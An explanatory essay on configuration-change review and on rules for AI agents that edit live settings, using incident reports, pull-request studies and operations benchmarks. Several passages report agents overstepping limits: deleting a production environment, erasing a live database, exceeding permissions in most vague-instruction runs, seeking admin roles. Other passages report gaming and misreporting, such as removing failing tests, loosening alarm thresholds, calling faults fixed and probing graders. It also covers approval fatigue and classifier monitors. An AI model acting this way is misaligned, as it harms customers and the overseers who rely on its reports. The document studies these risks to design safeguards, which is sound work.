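It is hard to know which machines will read a configuration value. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by one of Meta's engineers, explains that Meta once asked each service's owners to list the settings that could break it. The lists were often inaccurate because a service might use a library (a package of shared code) that read its own settings, and because the lists went out of date as services changed. Meta now automatically tracks which servers read which settings. If a service's owners could not compile an accurate list by hand, a reviewer on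 another team would have little chance of working it out from a diff.

### What got past Facebook's reviewers

Facebook's 2015 paper is useful here because the company reviewed configuration changes as rigorously as code. Its incidents therefore mostly show what reviewers missed.

Configuration changes are often small. Sun and colleagues cite a paper that found that 49.5% of configuration changes revised two lines. An edited line counts as two, so a two-line revision is often a single new value. About 8.7% of updates changed more than 100 lines, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management*. These figures don't show whether small changes are riskier.

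Facebook sorted the errors behind three months of high-impact incidents into three kinds:

- obvious mistakes, such as typing errors
- changes whose effect on the system's load was hard to predict
- valid changes that exposed a fault in the code

The last kind made up 22% of the configuration incidents, according to *Configuration Testing*. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (2020) adds that more than half of the misconfigurations in these incidents were subtle and technically valid. It also describes a setting that looked reasonable but, because of a quirk in the code, turned on detailed tracing of every request from every user. The tracing overloaded the web servers and databases and caused a serious outage.

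Sun and colleagues analysed hundreds of configuration incidents and write that typing errors and other trivial mistakes rarely cause them, because review and automatic checks remove such mistakes. They add that review and validation "alone can hardly detect" the usual causes. Facebook's figures support the general point, but "rarely" is too strong, because obvious mistakes still accounted for a sizeable minority of its incidents. In the 2011 study, values that plainly broke a rule made up between 38.1% and 53.7% of mistakes in individual settings. A company that has not yet automated its basic checks can probably still prevent many failures by doing so.

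Incidents also reveal only the errors that reviewers miss, because when a reviewer notices a missing zero and sends the change back, no incident follows and nobody counts it. Facebook's figures show that review let subtle errors through, but not how many it stopped.

### What reviewers notice in a short diff

Code reviewers mostly find problems that would not cause an outage. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research showing that most of the defects they find affect how easily people can understand and change the code, not its visible behavior. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. A diff that replaces 10 with 12 contains almost nothing that would make the code harder to understand or change, so reviewers have little of what they usually find.

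Several studies suggest that small changes get better reviews. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites one that found review more effective on smaller changes, and another in which larger changes did worse on every measure of effectiveness. It also quotes a developer who could not review more than 50 lines well. But small changes also receive fewer comments and go through fewer rounds of review. This may be only because they contain fewer problems, or because reviewers approve them without much scrutiny.

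Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 reviewed changes that each touched at least two files, and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. If it was, they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in more than 60% of files in changes that touched two or three files, 35.1% in changes that touched ten, and more than 59% in the largest changes. The researchers suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context.

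That explanation fits configuration well, but the study is weak evidence for it. Size and missed bugs were only slightly related overall (0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1), and a bug fix may be unrelated to the change before it. The researchers also excluded single-file changes, which include most one-line configuration edits.

Familiarity with the file seems to matter more than general reviewing experience. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews that caught security faults in Chromium OS with reviews that missed them. Reviewers were more likely to catch a fault if they spent longer on the review and had reviewed the same file before. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch one.

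Facebook would have had trouble finding reviewers who knew its configuration files. Of the files it generated from source code, 79.6% had been edited by only one or two people. The colleague who approved a change had often never edited the file, and may not have known the program that read it.

A short diff makes mistakes in the changed lines easier to spot, but it does not help when the danger comes from the number of servers that receive the change or from a bug in another program.

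### Approval boards

Some companies require approval from a change advisory board, a group outside the team proposing the change. In a 2021 review that covered these boards, the FCA analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019 and about 20,000 incidents that followed changes. It also used questionnaires and workshops.

The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that in some firms the board had not rejected any. The FCA questioned whether the boards gave much assurance and suggested they might work more like flight control, coordinating changes rather than judging them.

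A board that has never rejected a change has no record of stopping a bad one, so a firm should not count its approval as a strong safeguard without other evidence. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the board is careless, though. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the failure rate for major changes as 3.8%, so a board that approved everything would have been right about 96% of the time. A board might also improve proposals before voting, or discourage engineers from submitting bad ones.

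*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, uses DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017 to compare companies that use outside approval with companies that don't. Approval by an outside body had "no correlation with change fail rate", the share of changes that cause a failure (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). Teams that needed such approval were slower to release changes and to restore service after a failure. The book concludes that outside approval is worse than no approval process at all.

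According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail. Its later research supported this. A distant board misses problems because its members may not understand what a change will do.

The surveys cannot show that boards are useless, though. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* mentions that companies sometimes set up a board after a series of failures. If boards are more common at companies with fragile systems, they could prevent some failures and still show no correlation with the failure rate. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes, concludes that the findings prove boards mostly do harm, which is a stronger claim than the findings support.

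DORA still recommends that a colleague review each change during development, backed by automatic tests. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that companies with effective change management had much better availability, but that sending every change to a board made no measurable difference. Both sets of results support choosing a reviewer who knows the system over one who is merely independent of the team. A company that must prove independent approval to a regulator can usually use the same colleague, since the common rule is only that someone other than the author approves the change.

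### The case for leaving most changes alone

An engineer could reasonably reply that most small changes are harmless, and that reviewing all of them in full would take attention away from the dangerous ones. The FCA's figures support the first point, since 98.4% of changes caused no incident. The volume of changes supports the second, since firms in the sample averaged 35,000 changes each in the year, or 96 a day, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*.

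Meta's developers change more than 2,700 configuration values for its mobile apps on an average workday. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 225 hours a day, or the full-time work of 28 people. Meta requires review of these changes, so the typical review must either be much shorter or cover several values at once. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in approval processes, because reviewers then cannot concentrate on the changes that need close attention.

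The reply is right about attention, but it gives a company no way to choose which changes to skip. Firms in the FCA's sample classed some changes as major, and these failed more than twice as often as changes in general. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. The rest, more than four fifths, came from changes that nobody had classed as major, because there were so many of them. A firm that reviewed only its major changes would have missed these incidents, and to catch them it would have had to read 70 or 80 harmless changes for each one that failed.

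The average also doesn't show how severe the failures can be. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers, but of 24% of those that firms rated as high severity. The harm also adds up across many changes. Maurer reported that incidents at Facebook fell substantially at weekends, when traffic was as heavy as usual but employees made fewer changes. The only two weeks without incidents in one six-month period were Christmas week and the week when employees wrote performance reviews of each other. Most of these incidents were too minor for users to notice.

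Line count is a poor way to decide which configuration changes need careful review, though it is the easiest. By that measure, the change from 10 to 12 connections would look trivial at both the hotel chain and the shop. Reviewers could at least distinguish the two cases by the number of servers that read the value, which a system like Meta's can supply before anyone approves the change. That number would not have singled out Hadoop's security setting, where the danger came from an unknown bug.

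## What differs when an AI agent makes the change

If the checkout timeout is cut from 30 seconds to 3, the diff looks the same and customers are charged twice whether an agent or an engineer made the change. Any reason to treat agents differently must therefore come from something other than the edit, such as how many changes they make, what they have permission to change, or how much they know about the system.

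The evidence on these points comes from a few incidents described by journalists and companies, researchers' counts of agents' proposals in public repositories, and benchmarks of how well agents repair broken systems. None of these sources compares how often agents and engineers cause outages by changing live settings, so a company writing rules for agents has to infer the relative risk.

### Cost Explorer, December 2025

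AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that the agent had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026).

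A senior employee told the newspaper that in at least two recent outages, engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes would normally have needed a second person's approval, but they did not in these cases.

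Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Decoder (2026) that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise. Neither side has said whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the deletion.

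Amazon's position on the earlier outage is less clear. It told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its published reply then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier failure affected only an internal system outside AWS.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree more about the cause of the December outage than about the facts. Amazon does not dispute that the agent deleted the environment, and the sources also mention the permissions. If the broad role was to blame, a company should narrow it and can leave agents under the same rules as everyone else. If the agent's choice was to blame, agents also need their own limits on deleting things, because another agent could choose an equally drastic repair wherever its permissions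 allow one.

Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show how likely an engineer would have been to do so to fix a problem in a running service. Amazon also went beyond correcting the role by making peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

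The case is weak evidence about small edits. Deleting an environment is so drastic that anyone who saw the command before it ran would have had an obvious reason to stop it, but a reviewer who saw a change from 30 to 3 would not.

### Amazon's retail website, March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times reported that an internal document for a meeting about the outages had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Fortune (2026) adds that the document described the incidents in this series as having a "high blast radius".

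Amazon, however, says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon did not say which incident this was, so nobody outside the company can tell whether AI played any part in the six-hour outage.

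Internal documents obtained by CNBC give a somewhat different impression. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements can be true if the friction applies to all engineers' changes, whether or not they use AI.

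According to Amazon, a person made the harmful change, though the mistake began with an AI tool's reading of an old page. A rule that applied only to changes made by agents would not have covered it.

### How much agents now change

At a product launch in June 2026, Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments to its servers, up from under 3% six months earlier. The figure is Vercel's own, published to promote products for agents, and Vercel's customers may have adopted agents sooner than a bank would. It also counts code deployments, not changes to settings.

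Outside researchers can count pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept ("merge") or refuse. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by the startup Amplifying, reports that 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub, a site that hosts code, carried an agent's mark. The true share is probably higher, because much agent work carries no mark. Amplifying's numbers are good enough only for rough comparisons, because its page mixes current figures with older text. For example, the page gives one agent's weekly output as 286,000 pull requests in one place and as 135,000 to 155,000 in another.

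*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) counts agents' pull requests for infrastructure as code, the closest count to one of configuration changes. Infrastructure as code means files that describe the servers, networks and permissions a system should have, so that a tool can create them automatically. Agents produced fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total.

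Most of these pull requests looked like a developer's own work, and only marks in the commits revealed that an agent had taken part. Barrak and colleagues call these agents "silent", and their pull requests outnumbered those that openly named an agent by 2.6 to 1. A company that used account names to decide where its agent rules apply would miss most of what agents do.

None of these figures includes flags that agents change through a console or tool connection, so agents' share of changes to live settings is unknown.

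### Agents' proposals compared with engineers'

Studies of pull requests have found little evidence that agents handle configuration worse than they handle code, or worse than people do. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined changes made by five agents in public projects. Files in YAML, a common configuration format, made up 3.25% of the files the agents changed. A third of these YAML files controlled the pipelines that automatically build and test a program. Pipeline runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when agents changed the pipeline's configuration, and 74.87% of the time when agents left the configuration alone.

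Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code, but a successful run shows only that the pipeline finished without an error. The checkout program would still build with a timeout of 3 seconds, and an agent can also make a build succeed by removing the failing test.

Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 agent pull requests with pull requests by people from the same repository and about the same time, then looked for six wasteful patterns, such as oversized servers and logs that nobody deletes. Agents introduced at least one of these patterns in 10.4% of pull requests and people in 10.3%. This is good evidence that agents are no more likely than people to introduce waste, but wasteful settings seldom cause an outage.

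The same study has weaker evidence on riskier changes. Silent agents widened permissions in 14.2% of pull requests, compared with 9.8% for people, but the researchers don't consider the difference established. Silent agents made fewer changes that might destroy stored data (4.5% compared with 8.5%), though the researchers call those labels tentative. Maintainers accepted silent agents' changes to existing settings almost as often as people's, which is only mildly reassuring because a maintainer can approve a harmful value without noticing the problem.

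The median pull request from a silent agent changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a person's. A reviewer could more easily overlook a changed threshold in the larger pull request.

Agents' changes may also get less review. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both a program and its deployment configuration. In two datasets, 43.1% and 56.2% of a matched sample of these were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 19.0% of similar changes by people. Among outside contributors without write access to the project, people's pull requests received a review 82.7% of the time and agents' 63.6%.

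Soualhi and Suleiman could not detect all human review, because an engineer who checks an agent's work and then submits it under their own name leaves no record of the check. Their data are also more than a year old, but Amplifying found something similar in August 2026, when 44% of 268 merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer. Rahman and colleagues found almost the same share, 43%, for accepted changes in open-source projects. The lack of review may therefore be due as much to the habits of these projects as to agents.

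### Scores on operations tasks

Benchmarks give agents a working copy of a system, break it, and check whether the agents can repair it. *SREGym* (2026) required agents to find and fix faults in live test systems. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added tasks such as installing a storage system. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used real applications and kept traffic running while the agents worked. *SRE-Marathon* tested agents on a series of faults set off by changes.

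| Benchmark | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SREGym* | May 2026 | Agents diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of faults and repaired 40.4% to 78.5% |
| *InfraBench*, by Gao and colleagues | August 2026 | The best agent completed 77.8% of attempts perfectly |
| *SRE-Marathon* | September 2026 | The best agent handled at most 2 of 59 faults from start to finish |
| *Incident-Arena*, by Fu and colleagues | October 2026 | The best agent passed 64.3% of attempts |

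These scores are not comparable because the tasks and models differ. *SRE-Marathon*, which has by far the lowest score, did not use the strongest models of its time.

Gao and colleagues also checked the state of systems after agents had repaired them. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether services worked again, 80.9% of those on whether a repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. Durability matters for configuration because an agent can change a value in the running program without saving it. The service recovers, but the old value returns at the next restart.

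Few of these results include a human comparison. Fu and colleagues cite one benchmark that does, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Agents have been improving quickly, so this gap may shrink.

Repairing an unfamiliar system in 30 or 60 minutes is also much harder than changing a timeout, so a pass rate of 64.3% does not mean that about a third of an agent's routine edits would cause problems.

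### More changes each day

Suppose 0.5% of a company's configuration changes are harmful. (At the financial firms the FCA studied, 1.6% of all technology changes led to an incident.) If engineers make 20 changes a day, the company can expect one harmful change every ten days. If agents raise the number to 400 a day and the harmful share stays at 0.5%, it can expect two every day.

| Changes a day | Bad changes at a fault rate of 0.5% | Fault rate needed for one bad change in ten days |
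|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in ten days | 0.5% |
| 60 | 3 in ten days | 0.17% |
| 400 | 20 in ten days | 0.025% |

To have no more bad changes than before, the company would need to cut the fault rate from one change in 200 to one in 4,000. To do that, a new check would have to catch 19 of every 20 faults that now get through.

The table's arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how much the number of changes will grow. Monthly pull requests for infrastructure as code almost tripled between January 2025 and May 2026, from 12,700 to 35,400, and agents accounted for about a third of the increase. The middle row is therefore closer to what has happened so far in public projects. Some of the agents' changes also replace changes that engineers would have made anyway.

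Customers notice that the service fails more often with 400 changes a day than with 20, even though the number of improvements also rises 20-fold and the harm per improvement stays the same. More changes also make a failure harder to trace. If changes are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, an engineer investigating an outage has two or three changes from the previous hour to check when there are 20 a day, and 50 when there are 400. Google took 77 minutes to connect its app crashes with one deleted flag.

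Automated configuration changes are not unique to AI agents. Ordinary automation was already submitting 39% of Facebook's configuration changes in 2015. But engineers can examine an ordinary program once and expect it to keep making the same kind of edit. An agent works out each edit afresh, so engineers learn less about its next change from checking one it has already made.

### Inherited permissions

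Both accounts of the Cost Explorer outage support the claim that agents can inherit too much access.

An agent chooses its steps while it works, so nobody knows in advance which of the engineer's permissions it will use. Amazon objects that any tool run by an engineer inherits that engineer's permissions. A script does, but somebody wrote its steps beforehand and a colleague can read them. Engineers often have access they never need. It does no harm as long as they leave it alone, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try it.

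Fu and colleagues cite a study in which agents given incomplete instructions for operations tasks went beyond what they had permission to do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The instructions were deliberately vague, so agents with clear ones would probably do better, but people on busy teams often give vague instructions.

Companies can avoid the problem by giving an agent its own access instead of its user's. Vercel's operations agent, for example, has a separate identity and can only read data unless someone gives it more access. Companies still have to decide how much an agent should be able to change without approval.

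### Missing local knowledge

An agent can use only what it can read, so it lacks the unwritten knowledge that engineers gain from years of working on a system. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. Instead of removing duplicates, it erased the live site, including a database of years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

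In Amazon's retail incident, the tool had outdated information from a wiki page that an experienced colleague might have known to ignore.

An agent can read every use of a setting before it edits anything. When Google's engineers deleted a flag in September 2026, they missed one remaining reference to it. An agent could search for such references in minutes. Before the online shop raised its number of database connections, an agent could have checked how many connections other programs already held. An engineer could do the same, but few would spend an afternoon checking one number. Agents can also make these checks when they review other people's changes.

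An agent's ability to read widely is an advantage because it can supply much of what a diff leaves out, but it helps only with facts that are written down, correct and within the agent's reach. Reading Knight Capital's code would not have revealed that one of its eight servers still had the old version, so an agent would have had to inspect the servers. Reading more can also distract an agent. In *SREGym*, every agent diagnosed fewer faults when the researchers added unrelated disturbances to the system.

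An agent can search for every use of a setting, but it may not do so. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, told Nolan about an AI assistant's code that looked valid but was based on wrong assumptions about the underlying system. He said the code would have taken down the company's database. A team can trust the search more if the agent lists the uses it found, because an engineer can then spot a missing one.

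### One error in many places

A company's agents may all use the same model, instructions and internal documents. If one misunderstands a setting, the others may misunderstand it the same way, whereas different engineers would probably make different mistakes.

Suppose agents edit a setting in 40 services, and each edit has a 0.5% chance of breaking its service. If the mistakes are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one service will break, but it will probably be the only one. If all the edits rest on the same assumption, there is only a 0.5% chance of any failure, but all 40 services would break together. The expected number of broken services is 0.2 in both cases, so a company that tracks only its average fault rate would not see the difference. Customers would notice it, because when all 40 services break together, a service that normally takes over for another is down too.

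The risk of an agent repeating an error across many systems is mostly inferred, since none of the incidents described above involved it. There are signs that the conditions for it exist. In Amplifying's sample, 16.9% of the pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, or about 95% of those with any agent's mark. Ghaleb found one project in which agents had changed 810 different YAML files over 109 pull requests.

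Ordinary programs also repeat errors. In November 2025, Cloudflare's bot-detection program kept producing bad files until engineers stopped it. But repeated errors are easier to find once someone understands the first one. A company can also reduce the risk by not letting its agents edit all 40 services on the same day.

### Loosening a limit to finish the task

An agent told to stop an alarm could fix the underlying fault or raise the alarm's threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% of payments failing to 5% is sensible if the alarm was too sensitive, but it hides the problem if customers' payments really are failing. Configuration makes this shortcut unusually easy because many checks depend on a single number.

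Fu and colleagues' benchmark includes a separate safety test to catch agents that, for example, empty a queue of waiting work, grant overly broad permissions or turn off traffic. They also cite a benchmark of programming tasks in which researchers found a way around the automatic checks in 10.2% of runs.

Agents in *InfraBench* rarely ran obviously dangerous commands. An AI model reviewed 16,511 of their commands and flagged 27, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the system grading the agents. The flagged commands came from at most 27 of the 648 scheduled attempts, or about 4%. This kind of review can miss problems, especially a raised threshold that looks like a normal repair.

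These figures don't show that agents loosen limits more often than people do, and engineers silence alarms too. But an engineer who raises a threshold to silence an alarm overnight usually knows that the fault is still there and can tell the next shift. If an agent raises the threshold and reports the alarm as fixed, its colleagues may not learn that payments are failing until customers complain.

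## Deciding what an agent may change alone

If the shop lets an agent manage its settings, someone has to decide whether the agent may cut the checkout timeout on its own, cut it only as far as a fixed limit, or only propose the cut for an engineer to make. Companies decide this differently because they disagree about whether changes to settings need the same checks as changes to code, and about whether it matters that an agent made them.

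### Four positions

Some engineers would treat configuration exactly like code, keeping every setting in a repository and putting each new value through the same review, tests and staged rollout as a new line of the program. Their best argument is that the checkout program behaves the same way whether it reads the number 3 from its own code or from a settings page, so both should get the same checks. Facebook reviewed its configuration like code and still released changes within minutes. The rule would also keep agents out of the console, so they could only propose edits to files. But it would slow down kill switches, and it relies on review to catch the errors that matter, when a configuration diff leaves out much of what a reviewer needs.

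Others would apply the same rules whoever the author is. Amazon made a similar argument when it blamed a role with broad permissions, not its agent, for the Cost Explorer outage. The strongest reason is that a rule for agents works only if the company can tell which changes agents made. In the public projects that Barrak and colleagues studied, most agents' pull requests looked like a developer's own work. An engineer can also follow an agent's bad advice and make the change by hand, as happened at Amazon's online store. A rule based on the setting being changed covers both cases and gives nobody a reason to hide an agent's involvement. But many rules for engineers have gaps. They work because an engineer with access to everything leaves most of it alone, and because colleagues can keep track of 20 changes a day.

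Those gaps are the main argument for stricter rules for agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check stopped it. Delay is also less of a problem for a program than for a person. However, no published comparison shows that agents' changes to live settings fail more often than people's. If stricter rules mean more requests for approval, people may also stop reading the requests.

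The last position is to approve less beforehand and rely on staged rollout and rollback. Releasing a change to 1% of customers tests it on the real system, under conditions no reviewer knows about, such as the 60 database connections that other programs already hold. But a small release reveals only the harm that appears while engineers are watching, and some harm remains after a rollback. Knight Capital's broken function processed only 212 customer orders, but the firm lost $460 million that it never recovered.

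Relying on rollout and rollback makes sense for changes that are easy to undo, so a company has to sort its changes before adopting that approach. It should sort them by their possible effects rather than by author, because it often won't know who wrote them. Access rules, however, need to be stricter for agents than for engineers, since nobody can count on an agent to leave a permission unused.

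### How people answer an agent's requests

Many coding tools make an agent ask for approval before each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier, which checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked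 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the tool and published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with the classifier. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, so an engineer working on a live shop would probably be more careful. The drop after 50 requests may also be partly due to who gets that far, because people who click quickly see more requests. Even so, a check that misses six out of seven obvious dangers would have to improve a great deal before a company could rely on it to catch subtle ones.

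People also turn off permission requests. Among Claude Code's users, 62% had at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Even if a company requires agents to always ask for permission, its engineers may have turned the requests off.

The classifier would be little help with the checkout timeout. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and changing the timeout from 30 to 3 does not look like any of these. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

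Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They may have disliked the approach without seeing any danger in it, but they evidently read the plans. This favours asking a person to approve a whole change once, with the reasons for it, over asking about each command.

One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work on all his own code without asking, but goes back to checking its actions when the work affects other teams. He judges case by case how far a mistake could reach. A company can make the same judgement in advance and write it down.

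### Rating a change

Five questions are enough to sort most changes:

1. How many users, machines or services could the new value affect?
2. How quickly would it reach them all?
3. Would restoring the old value undo the harm, or only prevent more of it?
4. How soon would anyone notice the harm?
5. Does the change alter a safeguard or the agent's own permissions?

A safeguard here means any setting that limits or reveals harm, such as an alarm threshold, a spending cap or a filter.

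The agent should only propose a change, and leave a person to apply it, in any of these cases:

- The change alters a safeguard or the agent's own permissions.
- Restoring the old value would not undo the harm.
- The change could affect many users and would reach most of them before anyone noticed a problem.

An agent can act alone when a change affects few users and is easy to undo, and any harm would show up quickly. For other changes, it can act within preset limits. If nobody can say what those limits should be, the agent should propose the change rather than make it.

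The speed of a rollout matters mainly relative to how soon harm appears. If engineers notice the damage after five minutes, a bad value that takes four hours to reach everyone will harm few customers, but one that takes five seconds will harm them all.

Adding up a score for each answer would be simpler, but a good answer could then cancel a bad one. For example, deleting one customer's records affects hardly anybody but can't be undone without a backup.

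The rating should reflect the worst effect a setting could plausibly have, not the effect its editor intends. Cloudflare's staff expected no effect on customers when they turned off an internal testing tool in December 2025, but the change caused an outage.

Preset limits should cover more than the size of each change. If an agent may change the timeout on a product search by up to 5 seconds at a time, it can still cut the timeout from 30 seconds to 3 in six permitted steps. The company therefore needs to set a lowest permitted value as well as a largest permitted step. It should also cap how many services the agent can change in a day.

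The company should rate its settings before any agent asks to change them. Until a setting is rated, agents should only be able to propose changes to it. An agent can recommend a stricter rating but should never be able to loosen one, because the ratings are a safeguard.

These questions come from past failures, not from an experiment, and each company will have to draw its own line between few users and many. Here is how they would apply to five changes at the shop:

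| Change | Could affect | Spreads in | Restoring the old value | Harm shows | Alters a safeguard? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a new help page for staff | 20 employees | Seconds | Undoes the harm | In minutes | No | Act alone |
| Show 10 recommended products instead of 8 | All customers | Four hours, in stages | Undoes the harm | In minutes | No | Act within limits |
| Delete an obsolete flag | All customers | Seconds | Undoes the harm | In minutes | No | Propose |
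| Cut the checkout timeout from 30 seconds to 3 | All customers | Seconds | Leaves customers charged twice | On the next busy day | No | Propose |
| Raise the alarm for failed payments from 1% to 5% | Anyone whose payment fails | Seconds | Leaves earlier failures unnoticed | When payments next fail | Yes | Propose |

Deleting the obsolete flag would move to the middle level if the shop did it in stages. This gives teams a reason to build a way to make changes in stages, because agents can then do more of the work without waiting for an engineer.

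At the "propose" level, an approval can be out of date by the time the change is applied. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, has its system reread the current values before applying an approved change. If they differ from the values the proposal was based on, the system rejects the change. In the stricter version of the process, the approver must also be someone other than the proposer. The company treats that requirement as adjustable, because it is hard to meet when only a few people are on call.

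### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, already had a system for rating changes when a wrongly rated change shut down its network. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecoms regulator, gives the fullest account.

Rogers's mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network, which the company was upgrading in seven phases. It rated the first phase high risk. Its risk algorithm took previous success into account, so the rating fell to medium as phases finished without trouble, and then to low for the sixth phase. A low rating meant engineers did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from senior staff or give it extra scrutiny.

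At 4:43 a.m., staff carrying out the sixth phase deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which link customers' connections to the core, to tidy up the configuration files. The filter had limited how many routes (directions for sending data to other networks) these routers passed on. Without it, they flooded the core routers with routes. The core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. The core began to fail within two minutes.

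Deleting the filter triggered the outage by exposing a latent defect, the missing limit on the core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, including businesses that depended on Rogers for electronic payments, and many people could not reach 911.

Rogers's engineers could not get into the broken routers remotely because their remote access and their phones ran over the same network. The company had to send staff SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers had also made several changes that night, which left two possible causes, and technicians checked the core routers before the distribution routers. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, and service was not fully restored until the next morning.

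The algorithm used the success of the first five phases as evidence about the sixth, even though the sixth changed something different. Five successes would have been weak evidence even if all the phases had been identical, because a procedure that fails 45% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Even 500 changes without an incident are weak evidence that an agent can safely be given more freedom. At 400 changes a day, an agent could reach that number in less than two days. If one in 200 of its changes is harmful, there is still an 8% chance that the first 500 will all be harmless. Those 500 were probably also the easy ones, since the company kept the dangerous changes for people. A clean record can justify wider limits on the settings the agent has been changing, but it is little help in judging the others.

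Evidence about the change itself is a better reason to lower its risk rating. Rogers's new method allows laboratory tests to lower a rating. Xona Partners found that the method would have rated the filter's deletion as high risk, but warned that such a complex algorithm "could only be judged when put to the test". Laboratory tests would have caught this mistake only if the laboratory had imitated the real network closely enough for the flood of routes to appear.

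Under the five questions, an agent could have proposed deleting the filter but not deleted it alone, because the filter was a safeguard. This would have been true even though the first five phases had succeeded.

### Identities, credentials and read-only access

A rating doesn't restrict an agent whose access lets it ignore the rating. An agent told to keep the search timeout between 20 and 30 seconds can still enter 3, so the settings system has to reject any value the agent enters outside that range.

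A system can limit what an agent changes alone only if it can identify the agent's requests, so each agent needs its own identity. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the log shows the engineer's name and nobody can count the agent's changes or cap them. A separate identity also lets the company cut off a misbehaving agent during an outage without locking out the engineer who is trying to repair the damage. The log should also record who gave the agent its task.

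Credentials determine what a person or program may do in a system. A narrow credential might let an agent change only one setting in one service for one hour. In the Cost Explorer outage, such a credential would have prevented the agent from deleting the environment, whichever account of the cause is correct.

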